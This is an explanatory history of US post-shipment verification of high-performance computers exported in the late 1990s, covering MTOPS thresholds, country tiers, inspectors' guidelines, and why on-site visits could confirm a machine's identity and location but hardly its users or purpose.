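# What an on-site visit could establish about how an exported supercomputer was used

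## What was a post-shipment verification, and which computers did it cover?

A post-shipment verification is a check by government officials on an exported item and its operator after delivery. In the late 1990s the United States ran such checks on high-performance computers (HPCs), machines fast enough that US rules restricted their sale to countries of military or proliferation concern. Officials usually went to the address where the computer was supposed to be, looked at the machine, and tried to find out whether its use matched what the buyer had declared. Governments that restrict exports of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, now face much the same task.

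### Why one computer could serve a weather office or a weapons laboratory

Many unrelated kinds of work need the fast arithmetic that an HPC provides. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a background paper for the US Congress, lists weather forecasting and climate modelling alongside the simulation of nuclear weapons tests. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) adds the design of aircraft and cars as civilian uses, and of stealth aircraft, missile-tracking sensors and rocket motors as military ones. A weather office and a weapons laboratory could order the same model from the same manufacturer, then load different programs and data.

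*Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, summarises a US Department of Energy study, finished that June, of what HPCs could do for foreign nuclear weapons programs. The benefit depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good data from real nuclear tests. China stood to gain most, particularly if a treaty banned testing. India and Pakistan had both tested in May 1998, and the study concluded that the new data might let them make better use of quite modest HPCs. A country just starting out would probably manage only simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate. The same machine could therefore be much more useful to one laboratory than to another, for reasons that nobody could see by looking at it.

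Much less was known about uses other than nuclear weapons. Officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had no information for GAO on how particular countries would use HPCs for missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or conventional arms. A Stanford University paper of the same year, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, gave three conditions that must hold for controls on these machines to work. There must be important security problems that cannot be solved well without an HPC, countries of concern must have the skill to pursue them, and the computers must have features that make control possible. Visits are relevant to the third condition.

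### How the thresholds and tiers worked

Exporters and customs officers could apply a rule about a computer's speed, but not one about its usefulness for weapons, since nearly all computers were useful for weapons. The US government rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a license above a set figure. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report on the licensing rules, explains that a higher rating meant more raw computing power in principle. The rating did not measure how fast a given machine would run a given program. It depended on the machine's configuration (its processors, memory and internal connections), so changing the configuration could change the machine's legal status.

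According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the Commerce Department raised the threshold from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994 and 2,000 in 1996. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Johnston points out that early supercomputers were large, few in number, and dependent on their makers for support, which made it hard to acquire and run one secretly. By the late 1980s buyers had other ways to reach similar speeds, and in the 1990s large numbers of ordinary commercial processors wired together could do work that had once needed a custom-built machine.

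The visits of the late 1990s took place under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), a rule in effect from January 1996. The bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Its rule sorted every country into one of four tiers. A country's tier determined how fast a computer sold there could be before the seller had to apply for a license.

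| Tier | Examples | When the exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users and uses; above 7,000 MTOPS for everyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Near-total embargo |

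The bureau defended the numbers mainly by arguing that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be on sale worldwide within two years. It also judged that machines at or above 10,000 MTOPS had a significant number of strategic applications. GAO criticized both the forecast and the tiers. The 1995 Stanford study behind the change had concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control, but GAO found no empirical evidence in it for that conclusion. Officials also could not explain why, if the study was right, they had set the limit for military buyers in Tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS. Commerce replied that computing power was secondary for many military applications, although the Defense Department's list of critical technologies treated high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare.

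The band between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS in Tier 3 matters most for the history of the visits. An exporter could ship a computer in this band to a civilian user without a license, under what the rules later called a license exception, but needed a license to ship the same machine to a military or weapons-related user. The bureau gave the example of a graphics workstation rated at 5,000 MTOPS, which could go to a civilian user in India without an individual license. If the buyer had been an Indian missile laboratory, the exporter would have needed to apply for one.

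The 1996 rule made exporters responsible for telling civilian buyers from military ones. Companies had to screen their customers, decide whether a sale needed a license, and keep records of each sale. With fewer licenses required, Commerce approved 42 HPC license applications in fiscal 1997, down from 395 in fiscal 1995. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sent 77 HPCs to China and 19 to India, all without individual licenses. GAO thought screening was hardest in countries like these. In China it could be difficult to tell whether an organisation was civilian or military, and sometimes only the US government had the information needed to decide. Some companies sold through resellers, did not know who the final user was, and reported the reseller's name instead.

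### What the 1997 law required, and who made the visits

In 1997, American high-performance computers (HPCs) exported without licenses were found at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and with a military user in China. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

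Section 1213 of that act required the Secretary of Commerce to conduct a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported from the United States to a Tier 3 country, with or without a license, on or after November 18, 1997, the day the act became law. In the official US Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*, an editors' note beside section 1213 mistakenly dates the enactment to November 18, 1998. The note beside the same words in section 1212, the act itself, and the Commerce Department's rule putting it into effect all give 1997.

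The act also limited the judgment that the 1996 rule had left to companies. An exporter now had to notify Commerce before shipping a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian user in Tier 3. Commerce passed the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and if any agency objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), which implemented the act, extended the notice requirement to parts that the exporter knew would push an existing machine past 2,000 MTOPS. It also required a written report within 30 days of each shipment, giving the user's name and address, a contact person, and the model or serial numbers of the goods. Inspectors could compare the machine with this report during a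 visit.

In July 1999 the executive branch raised the license level for civilian users in Tier 3 to 12,300 MTOPS. For a few months, Congress still required Commerce to check machines above 2,000 MTOPS, including some far slower than any that these users needed a license to buy. That October, Congress tied the verification level to the level for advance notices so that the two would rise together.

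Two kinds of US officials made the visits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a review of how Commerce was carrying out the new law, describes teams from the Bureau of Export Administration, typically two agents, who visited a country or group of countries for two to three weeks. On the same trip, they also checked prospective buyers for pending license applications and explained US export rules to local businesses. Elsewhere, officers of the US and Foreign Commercial Service, already stationed at American embassies and consulates, did the checks. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that the people doing the verifications had received no computer-specific training. US officials also could not make these visits everywhere, since Britain, Germany and France did their own checks and sent Washington the results, and China admitted no American inspectors for this purpose before an arrangement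 in June 1998.

### Four claims that a visit might support

The act gave detailed rules for notices and deadlines but never defined what a verification had to establish. Section 1213 told Commerce to conduct one for each computer and to report the results to Congress every year, along with the intended user and the intended use. The Arms Control Association and GAO both interpreted this broadly. The Arms Control Association understood the law as a duty to verify the actual uses of the machines, and GAO's 1999 review described it as a duty to verify that the right user was operating them for the intended purpose. But GAO had reported a year earlier that the checks, as Commerce traditionally carried them out, established where a computer was, not how it was used.

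Much of the confusion goes away if one separates what a visit might be asked to support into four claims:

1. This is the machine that the exporter shipped, and it is here.
2. It is configured as declared.
3. These people use it.
4. They use it for this purpose.

Each claim relates to a different part of the export rules. Identity and location matter because a computer that has left its declared site may be at one that could never have obtained a license. Configuration matters because the thresholds were based on speed. GAO noted that buyers could raise the speed of some HPCs by adding processor boards without the maker's help or knowledge, so a machine shipped at 1,900 MTOPS, which did not require verification, could in theory end up well above the threshold. The claim about users matters because the whole Tier 3 exception depended on the distinction between civilian and military, and it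 has to include people who use the computer only over a network. Purpose has to be established separately because a civilian institute can do weapons work, and the 1996 rule excluded military and weapons-related uses as well as users.

The claims also call for different evidence. An inspector can identify a machine by its serial number and, with enough knowledge of the hardware, compare its processors with the paperwork. But the outside of the machine doesn't show everyone who has an account on it or which programs it ran last month. A visit can therefore fully confirm the claims about hardware but adds little evidence about users and purpose. This matters because, for computers in the 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS band, the user and the purpose determined whether a sale had been legal without a license.

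Commerce classed each completed check as favorable or unfavorable, without reporting separately on the computer's identity, location, users and purpose. An official of the Bureau of Export Administration told GAO that a favorable check meant that someone had seen the computer on site and that nothing was inconsistent with the license or the license exception. A favorable check was therefore positive evidence of the computer's identity and location, but for its users and purpose it meant only that the inspectors had noticed nothing wrong.

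## What could an inspector establish by looking at the machine?

Commerce gave the officials who made the visits written guidelines with six things to find out. The list appears in GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999), the review of how Commerce carried out the 1997 law:

1. The computer's serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it.
2. Its location, with a full address, telephone and fax numbers and a contact person if someone had resold or transferred it.
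3. Whether its use matched the stated purpose.
4. Whether anyone had remote access (use of the computer over a network from somewhere else) and, if so, who and why.
5. Whether it stood in a secure area, and whether the security suited its function or seemed too strict for a commercial site.
6. Whether any activity seemed inconsistent with the declared use, such as military ownership or the organisation's involvement in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

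Inspectors needed something to compare each answer with. For most items that meant paperwork from the exporter.

### The exporter's paperwork

The main document was the post-shipment report, which the exporter had to send to Commerce after shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. From November 12, 1998, under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers; Post-shipment Verification Reporting Procedures* (1998), the report had to contain:

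- the exporter's name, address and telephone number
- the number of the advance notice or the license
- the date of export
- the end user's name, address and telephone number, and a point of contact
- the carrier
- the air waybill or bill of lading number
- a description of the goods and their quantity, by model number, serial number and MTOPS rating
- a signed and dated statement that the report was accurate to the best of the exporter's knowledge

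Exporters did not have to report serial numbers at first. The Bureau of Export Administration's February 1998 rule asked for model numbers *or* serial numbers, and for no performance rating. The stricter version took effect only five days before the first year of mandatory visits ended on November 17, 1998, so the reports for most of that year's 390 exports could have omitted the serial number without breaking any rule. An inspector with such a report could confirm that a machine of the right model was at the right address, but would have had to ask the exporter which unit it was supposed to be.

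None of the eight fields covers what the computer was for. The government learned the intended use from the advance notice, which exporters gave on the same form as a license application. In 1999 the executive branch planned to raise the notice level above the level for visits, and the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) expected to need another rule to make exporters report the intended use of computers between the two levels.

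Exporters also held records. Since January 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration had required them to record the date, value, end user, intermediaries, performance rating and end use of each export of computers at or above 2,000 MTOPS. Under the February 1998 rule, the Bureau could also make an exporter keep records of its visits to the site, for example to install or service the machine. These visit records could be valuable because a service engineer has a reason to open the cabinet.

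As of July 2026, the *High performance computers* section of the Code of Federal Regulations still requires the report for the computers it covers, with nearly the same eight fields but a newer unit of performance instead of MTOPS. For exports to China, the exporter must also include the number of the end-user certificate that the Chinese government issues. The report still has no field for the computer's purpose.

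### What a serial number proves

A serial number identifies a single unit of a model. If the number on the machine matches the number in the report, the inspector has very good evidence that this is the unit the exporter shipped. Somebody could move the plate to another cabinet, but that would take deliberate fraud, and a buyer who merely resold the machine would not have bothered. Comparing the numbers takes a minute and requires no knowledge of computers.

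A matching serial number is evidence about the labeled unit but not about what is inside it, since the number stays the same whether the cabinet holds four processors or forty. Buyers could add processor boards to some models without the manufacturer's knowledge, so the inspector had to check for upgrades separately. GAO's list qualifies only this check with "if possible." Exporters also had to report parts that they knew would take an existing machine past 2,000 MTOPS, so some upgrades were on file. Parts from anyone else would be missing from the file, and to detect them the inspector had to look inside, count the processors and work out what the count meant.

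### From a processor count to a performance rating

A technical note in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) gives a three-step method for calculating the rating, which is called composite theoretical performance (CTP). The calculation starts from the "computing element", typically one arithmetic unit inside a processor.

The first step is to find how fast each element works. For floating-point arithmetic, which most scientific programs use, the rate R is 1/t, where t is the time in microseconds for an addition or a multiplication, whichever is faster.

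The next step adjusts for the length of the numbers the element handles, using the factor L = 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the length in bits. L is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. The element's theoretical performance is TP = R × L.

Finally, combine the elements, ordered from fastest to slowest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The coefficients C reflect how closely the elements are connected. When elements work at the same time and share memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others has a coefficient of 0.75.

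A hypothetical processor with a single 64-bit floating-point unit that finishes an addition every 0.002 microseconds performs 1/0.002 = 500 million operations per second. The word-length factor L is 1 for 64-bit operations, so the processor rates 500 MTOPS. A machine with n of these processors sharing memory rates 500 × (1 + 0.75 × (n − 1)). Five processors rate exactly 2,000 MTOPS, which is not above the threshold for visits, but six rate 2,375, which is.

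For processors that have separate memories and communicate over data channels, the coefficient is at most 0.75 up to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Slow channels can reduce it further. Machines joined only by a local area network, the ordinary kind that links office computers, are not added together at all. The same processors can therefore produce very different ratings:

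| Arrangement of the 500-MTOPS processors | Rating (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1 processor | 500 |
| 5 sharing memory | 2,000 |
| 6 sharing memory | 2,375 |
| 12 sharing memory | 4,625 |
| 19 sharing memory | 7,250 |
| 64 sharing memory | 24,125 |
| 64 with separate memories and fast channels | 21,725 |
| 64 separate computers on a local area network | 500 each |

The inspector can therefore check the reported rating by counting processors. An exporter who reports a machine of this type at 2,375 MTOPS has in effect reported six processors. If the inspector finds twelve, somebody has upgraded the machine, and it now rates 4,625. With nineteen, it would exceed 7,000 MTOPS, the level at which even a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed a license until July 1999. The check needs no test program, because the formula uses execution times certified by the manufacturer. The formula also assumes that elements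 run simultaneously if the manufacturer says so in a manual or brochure. Someone in Washington with the right parts list could do the calculation.

Getting the right parts list is harder. The formula counts elements, and a unit that performs an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle counts as two, so the inspector needs the manufacturer's data on what each chip can do as well as the number of chips. The inspector also has to see how the processors connect. If the operator prints out a list of the installed hardware instead of opening the cabinet, the inspector has to trust the operator's list.

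When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced composite theoretical performance (CTP), it called the measure difficult to calculate and said that it could overstate the scientific ability of computers built from ordinary microprocessors by as much as a factor of two. People had suggested simpler and more rigorous alternatives since 1999, including just counting processors, but the bureau found that all of them raised problems of definition or needed even more of the manufacturers' proprietary data than CTP did. Even a rough processor count was still useful to an inspector, because it would reveal a large discrepancy without an exact rating.

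### The address and the contact person

An inspector can check the machine's location directly by comparing where it stands with the end user's address in the report. Officials told GAO that this step assures the government that nobody has physically diverted the computer, although the assurance holds only for the day of the visit.

The comparison depends on the exporter having named the real end user, and some had named a reseller. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) describes a company that gave the end use of several overseas sales as "resale". An inspector working from such a record would arrive at a dealer's office and would then ask the dealer where the machine went, which is why the guidelines called for full contact details after a resale. Such enquiries could work well. Commerce followed up two computers sent to a distributor and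 found that they had been resold to a military end user, in apparent violation of the export rules.

An inspector also learned a good deal if the machine was not at its address. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a move to another building, but the inspector could then ask the user to show where the machine had gone.

### The stated purpose and the remote users

The third item, use consistent with the stated purpose, sounds like the most important part of the visit. The inspector compares the activity at the site with the purpose given in the advance notice or the license. Some mismatches would be obvious even without computer expertise, for example if the notice describes a weather service and the building belongs to a missile design bureau.

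The difficult case is a user who has a plausible civilian purpose and is also doing something else. The exporter usually knows the purpose because the buyer stated it, so the inspector learns little when the buyer's staff repeat it during the visit. A screen showing a weather model is slightly better evidence, but only of what the machine is doing at that moment. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that it is easy to conceal how a computer is being used, and that finding out would take experts with access to the machine's internal data.

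Remote access is harder still to establish. An inspector can see that a machine has a network connection, but has to rely on the staff or the computer's own records to learn who is at the other end and what they use the machine for. The post-shipment report has no field for this information, so for a machine exported without a license there might be nothing to compare the answer with. License applications were a little better, since GAO found that when Commerce needed more information to process one, it often concerned remote users. If the staff admit that outsiders use the machine, the inspector gets names to check, but a denial is much less informative.

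### Security and signs of military work

For the fifth item, security, the inspector compares the site with expectations rather than with a document. Armed guards at a university computing centre would seem odd, but a bank or a telephone company has good reasons to lock up its computers, and so does anyone who has just bought a very expensive machine. The United States could also require the end user to limit access as a condition of a license, so a locked door might show only that the user was keeping the agreement. Strict security is a reason to ask more questions, but the inspector would still have reason to ask them where security is ordinary, because a weapons program could borrow time on a computer in an unguarded university basement.

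The last item on GAO's list concerns the organisation more than the computer. The inspector looks for signs that a military body owns or operates the machine, or that the user helps to design, make, store, use or test nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This item does not mention missiles, although the 1996 rule excluded missile work from the license exception along with work on those weapons. An inspector could still have counted missile work as an activity inconsistent with the declared use.

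Clear evidence of military ownership would be nearly decisive, because the machine was exported without a license on the basis that its user was civilian. Finding no such evidence would mean less, because a civilian organisation's ties to an army often consist of funding, personnel or contracts, which an inspector is unlikely to notice in the computer room.

Between February 1998 and March 1999 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 59 exports proposed in advance notices. GAO reported that 29 of these were to telecommunications companies and similar users in China, which the agency's officials believed had close ties to the Chinese military. The agency based its objections on what the government already knew or suspected about the buyers, without a visit. An inspector with that information would be better able to judge how the machine was used than one who had only the exporter's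 report.

### What the inspectors were trained to see

The Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that the inspectors could not determine how a computer was being used because they lacked computer training and because concealment is easy. The second reason would have applied to trained inspectors as well.

Inspectors' lack of training mattered more for some of the six items than for others. It made no difference to reading a serial number or confirming an address. Export enforcement agents, who investigated violations for a living, may have been better than a computer scientist at noticing inconsistencies in a company's story. Training would have helped most with the configuration, where an inspector had to recognise a processor board, know whether the processors shared memory and notice when a printout did not match the hardware. To establish the machine's purpose and its remote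 users, even an expert would have needed permission to examine its records, which had to be negotiated with the user and the host government.

### What "favorable" added up to

Commerce summarized all six answers in a one-word result. For a "favorable" result, the official only had to see the computer and find no sign of an inconsistency between its actual and intended end use. An "unfavorable" result meant that the official had found such an inconsistency, which the bureau's Office of Export Enforcement might then investigate, depending on how serious it was.

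The more likely an inspector was to notice an inconsistency, the stronger the evidence when none is found. As an invented example, suppose that one computer in ten has left its declared site, and that a visit would reveal this 99 times out of 100. If the visit finds nothing wrong, the chance that the computer is missing falls from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that one computer in ten is doing undeclared weapons work, and that a visit would reveal this only one time in ten. If the visit finds nothing wrong, the chance of weapons work falls only from 10 percent to about 9 percent. Nobody measured the real detection rates, but the laboratory officials' comments suggest that the rate for hidden use was low.

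Commerce told Congress that all 104 verifications completed for the first year's exports were favorable. The record was perfect partly because it left out the one known problem case, two computers that had passed from a distributor to a military user. Commerce was still investigating that case, and GAO listed the verification as not completed. If the two computers had been counted, 104 of 106 results would have been favorable.

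## Could an inspector tell what the computer had been running, and for whom?

The kind of visit Commerce ran could not answer either question. GAO concluded in September 1998 that post-shipment verifications, as officials had traditionally conducted them, "do not verify computer end use". It repeated this judgment to the Senate in May 2000, after Commerce had reported on its first year of mandatory visits. In the same testimony, GAO said that officials checked for the intended use "to the extent practical". The two statements are compatible because the guidelines told officials to find out how the machine was used, but in practice they could do little more than ask and look around.

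The judgment came largely from the Energy Department laboratory officials who thought that use was easy to conceal. Their laboratories design US nuclear weapons and had some of the fastest computers in the world. Reviewing the machine's internal data could still reveal how it had been used, but GAO added that this would be costly and intrusive and would need sophisticated analysis by experts. All this is expert opinion, and GAO cited no trial in which one person hid a job and another looked for it. Other US officials, who had little reason to understate what the visits could show, agreed that the visits established only that the computer was physically there.

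### What an expert would have had to read

Many HPCs of the period ran some version of Unix, which can keep a usage log recording who ran which program, when, and for how long. An accurate log is much better evidence than a glance at the screen, since it can cover every job for months. At a weather office, the log should show the forecasting program starting at the same hours every day. If another account used the whole machine for forty hours every weekend, the inspector could ask why. Some export licenses required log inspection for this reason, although Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they no longer read logs themselves.

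The user's own staff keep the computer's log, and an administrator can turn logging off or delete entries. An inspector could add up the logged hours and compare them with the time the machine had been switched on, but ordinary idle time would also explain a gap. Even a complete log identifies each program only by name, and the person who wrote or installed the program chose that name, so a weapons program could be logged as "forecast".

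To learn more than a program's name, an expert has to read the program. Programmers write source code, which a specialist in the same field can follow, and a compiler translates it into the instructions that the processor runs. A user can keep the translated version on the machine and store the source code somewhere else. An expert can work backwards from the translated version, but this is slow, and a busy machine may hold hundreds of programs.

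The programs may also be gone. GAO told the Senate that an HPC needs application software to solve complex problems. A weapons laboratory's computer therefore differs from a weather office's mostly in its software and data, which are the easiest things to remove. With a few days' notice, an operator could copy the weapons files to tape, erase them, and load them again once the inspectors had left. But erased files leave traces on a disk until new data overwrite them, so an expert with a full copy of the disks might find something.

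But few users would let officials of a foreign government take away a full copy of their disks, often to check a purchase that had been legal without a license. A telephone company's computer may hold its customers' call records, and a university's may hold unpublished research. Even a request that would disclose much less could fail. Energy Department officials could not get access to test the performance of Param, a computer that India had developed itself, though in that case the United States had no export rights to enforce.

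### The chance that one look finds the job

Without the logs and files, an inspector can see only what the computer is doing at the time of the visit. Suppose, for illustration, that barred jobs take up 5 percent of the computer's running time, at random moments. A single unannounced look would have a 5 percent chance of coinciding with one of these jobs. Twenty independent looks would have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of coinciding with a barred job at least once, and it would take 59 looks to reach 95 percent.

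The inspector also has to recognise the job. If the chance of that is r, each look succeeds with probability 0.05r, and at least one of n independent looks succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.05r)ⁿ.

| Independent looks | Inspector recognises every barred job | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

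An inspector without computer training probably falls towards the right of the table. The law required one verification per computer. Twenty checks on each of the 390 computers exported in the first year would have totalled 7,800, and Commerce completed 104.

Independent observations are also hard to get. Five percent of a year is about 18 days, and a design team might well use its 18 days in one stretch. If an inspector looks at the screen twenty times during a two-day visit, nearly all of the looks will fall either inside that stretch or outside it, so they provide only slightly more information than a single look.

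All of these figures apply only to surprise visits. If the operator knows the date, the chance of catching a barred job can fall to zero, because the operator can run the job the following week. The delay is little trouble when the barred work needs only a small share of the machine. Commerce officials told GAO that they had made no short-notice visits, even where a license allowed them.

If one computer in ten does barred work 5 percent of the time, one unannounced look that finds nothing lowers the chance that the inspected computer is among them only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent, even if the inspector would recognise any barred job on sight. Twenty independent looks that all found nothing would lower it to about 4 percent.

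### Why civil and military jobs look alike

An inspector could not always tell from a computer's speed whether it was used for weapons work or civilian work, because both can run on computers of similar speed. GAO's testimony of May 2000 lists military applications and the ratings of the computers that supported them, drawn from the two Stanford University studies on export controls. Nuclear blast simulation is listed at 10,457 to 21,125 MTOPS and weather forecasting at 20,000 to 22,000, so a computer rated at 21,000 MTOPS could be doing either.

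This overlap is limited as evidence about the visits. It covers only the range from 20,000 to 21,125 MTOPS, which is far above the speed of most exported machines. About 85 percent of the HPCs that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997 were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. Weather forecasting is on the list because armed forces need forecasts, so GAO was not really comparing civil work with military work.

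Better figures for slower machines come from a select committee of the House of Representatives, which investigated China's acquisition of American technology. The Cox Committee (1999), named after its chairman, Christopher Cox, gave speeds for both weather models and nuclear weapons work. Put together with GAO's, the figures look like this:

| Work | Computer's rating (MTOPS) | Source |
|---|---|---|
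| Global weather model, 75-mile resolution | about 200 | Cox Committee |
| Nuclear weapons of intermediate design, some test data | 1,000–4,000 | Cox Committee |
| Design of the Joint Strike Fighter, a US combat aircraft | 4,000–6,000 | GAO |
| Nuclear weapons of intermediate design, no test data | 4,000–10,000 | Cox Committee |
| Tactical weather model, 30-mile resolution | above 10,000 | Cox Committee |
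| Nuclear blast simulation | 10,457–21,125 | GAO |
| Weather forecasting; effect of blasts on underground structures | 20,000–22,000 | GAO |

The committee put China, India and Pakistan in the 1,000 to 4,000 row, a range that covers a large share of the computers the visits were meant to check. Weather forecasting spans the whole table.

Weather models need such a wide range of computing speeds because forecasters can always use a faster computer. Going from a 75-mile grid to a 30-mile grid puts 2.5 times as many points in each horizontal direction and requires time steps about 2.5 times shorter, which multiplies the work for the same area by 2.5³, or about 16. The committee's two figures differ by a factor of at least 50. The rest of the gap may come from extra layers of atmosphere, more detailed physics or a tighter deadline. A forecaster can therefore plausibly justify wanting almost any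 computer.

The committee also noted that many programs can run on slower machines if the user accepts less detail or a longer wait, so a modest computer, or a small share of a larger one's time, does not rule out weapons work. Over a year, five percent of the time on a 5,000-MTOPS machine provides as many theoretical operations as a 250-MTOPS machine running continuously. The committee put the requirement for rudimentary and intermediate nuclear weapons at 200 to 400 MTOPS for a country with good test data.

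The calculations are also similar. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, stores the pressure, temperature and wind in each one, works out from the neighbouring cells how these will change in the next few minutes, and repeats this many thousands of times. A simulation of an explosion can do the same with cells of metal and explosive, since metal under enough pressure flows like a liquid. Both jobs keep all the processors busy, fill a large memory and produce large tables of numbers. But a nuclear weapons program has to model neutrons and materials at extreme densities, which no forecaster needs. A physicist reading the source code would notice this, but an export enforcement agent looking at the output probably would not.

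In some cases, even the source code would not help, because the same program can serve military and civilian purposes. The Cox Committee concluded that China was interested in modelling how chemical and biological agents spread from different weapons in different weather. A civilian agency might run a very similar calculation to predict where the smoke from a factory fire will go. The two runs could differ only in a few inputs, such as the substance, the amount and the height of release. To tell them apart, the inspector would need those inputs and would probably have to know who had asked for the results.

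In July 1997, China's Foreign Ministry denied press reports that Chinese buyers had diverted American supercomputers to military use. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Denies Military Use of Supercomputers* (1997), its spokesman said the machines were for weather forecasting, earthquake disaster prevention and other scientific research. These are ordinary reasons to buy a supercomputer, but they are hard for an inspector to test. GAO's list gives the same computing speed for weather forecasting as for calculating a blast's effect on an underground structure, and an earthquake engineer may also have good reason to calculate how shock waves shake buried structures. An inspector who found a weather or earthquake program running would have confirmed the spokesman's account without learning much about what else the machine did.

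Inspectors also lacked a description of what they were looking for. GAO found that the executive branch had not identified how countries of concern might use HPCs for any military purpose except nuclear weapons. Knowing how American laboratories did the work was only a partial substitute. The 1998 Stanford study, quoted by the Cox Committee, warned that foreign scientists might have cleverer methods with different computing requirements.

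### Who else could log in

Even if an inspector could recognise every job, some might belong to people working off site. HPCs were expensive, so their owners commonly shared them among many users. The operating system gives each user an account and divides the processors' time among their jobs, and a user with a network connection can start a job from another city.

The best-known example was a Power Challenge XL at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that runs research institutes across China. The California company Silicon Graphics made the computer and sold it to the Academy in March 1996 without an export license, according to *Prepared Testimony by Gary Milhollin Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing*. Milhollin directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington research group that wanted tighter export controls. The group's *Supercomputer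 Export Controls* (1997) gives the computer's speed as about six billion operations per second, which would fall between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS if that was its official rating. The report also lists work by the Academy on missiles, uranium enrichment and the effects of underground nuclear tests.

Milhollin argued that because the computer was on a network linking China's high-tech institutes and universities, anyone in China who was designing a nuclear weapon could use it. There is decent evidence for the shared access. A speaker at a 1997 U.S. Senate hearing quoted the Academy's own description of the machine, which advertised its power as available to major scientific users. The network connection shows that a weapons designer could have used the computer, but it is weak evidence that one did.

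If American officials had visited this machine, they could have found the right computer at the right address, with scientists from a civilian academy running scientific programs on it, all consistent with the declared use. Stephen Bryen (1999), who had headed the Pentagon's technology-export office in the 1980s, told Congress that verifying a computer's site would not prove civilian use, because almost all of China's HPCs ran in national networks, including the Academy's. Even if he overstated the share, officials visiting one address could learn little about how a computer was used when its users were spread over many.

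### What an inspector could ask about accounts

Officials could have turned the guidelines' question about remote access into more specific requests:

- a list of accounts, with each holder's name, employer and most recent login
- the names of the outside organisations whose staff had accounts
- the programs that each outside user could run, and any limit on computing time
- a diagram of the network connections
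- the name of the person who approved new accounts

An inspector could learn more by having the administrator call up the list of accounts on the screen instead of supplying a printed copy, and by asking two members of staff separately who the outside users were. A careless operator might well reveal something. The answers would also give officials in Washington names to compare with what they already knew about Chinese or Indian weapons programs, and those names may have been the most valuable information about use that a visit could provide.

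But colleagues can share an account's name and password. The log usually records the last computer from which a user connected, so if someone at a missile institute connects through a university's computer, the log shows the university. An outsider can also avoid the network by giving a tape to a member of staff, who runs the job under their own account, so that the outsider appears in no record.

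The licensing authorities later began asking for the information about remote users before the sale. Under BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which was on the bureau's website in 2004, every application had to state whether there would be remote users, where they were and whether their access would be full or limited. Full access lets a user run any program, while limited access allows only certain software, such as a company's financial system.

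BIS distinguished between remote users with full access to the computer and those who could run only certain applications. This reduced the number of people whose programs mattered, since there is little need to worry about what an accounts clerk in another city is running if the clerk can open only the billing system. For remote users with full access who were not tied to a specific application, BIS might require an addendum for each remote site to the Security Safeguard Plan, the list of protective and monitoring duties that the end user signs. In most cases, someone at that site had to sign the addendum. For remote users in a large corporation who could run only certain applications, one plan signed at the parent company or by the system administrator was enough.

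This guidance came after the visits of the late 1990s. It applied to license applications, so exporters did not face these questions about computers that went to civilian buyers under the license exception. The exporter's answers described who was supposed to have access, so an inspector would still have needed some way to find out whether anyone else had gained access.

### Why universities and telephone companies worried reviewers

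BIS listed universities, research institutions and military users as buyers that got closer scrutiny, especially if remote users would have full access. A university in a Tier 3 country would most likely need its own government to certify its safeguard plan, as a military buyer would. This strictness is understandable because a university combines most of the difficulties described above. Its researchers write their own programs, so full access is normal. Students and visitors come and go, and each department does different work. Some professors also have defense contracts, and their programs run beside everyone else's.

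The statements of purpose from such places could be nearly impossible to disprove. In 1997, a Hong Kong reseller told Sun Microsystems, an American manufacturer, that the buyer was a college that would use the computer for education and research and sometimes to develop applications for outside projects. Almost any program would fit that description. According to the Cox Committee, Chinese officials later called the statements fictitious and said that the college did not exist.

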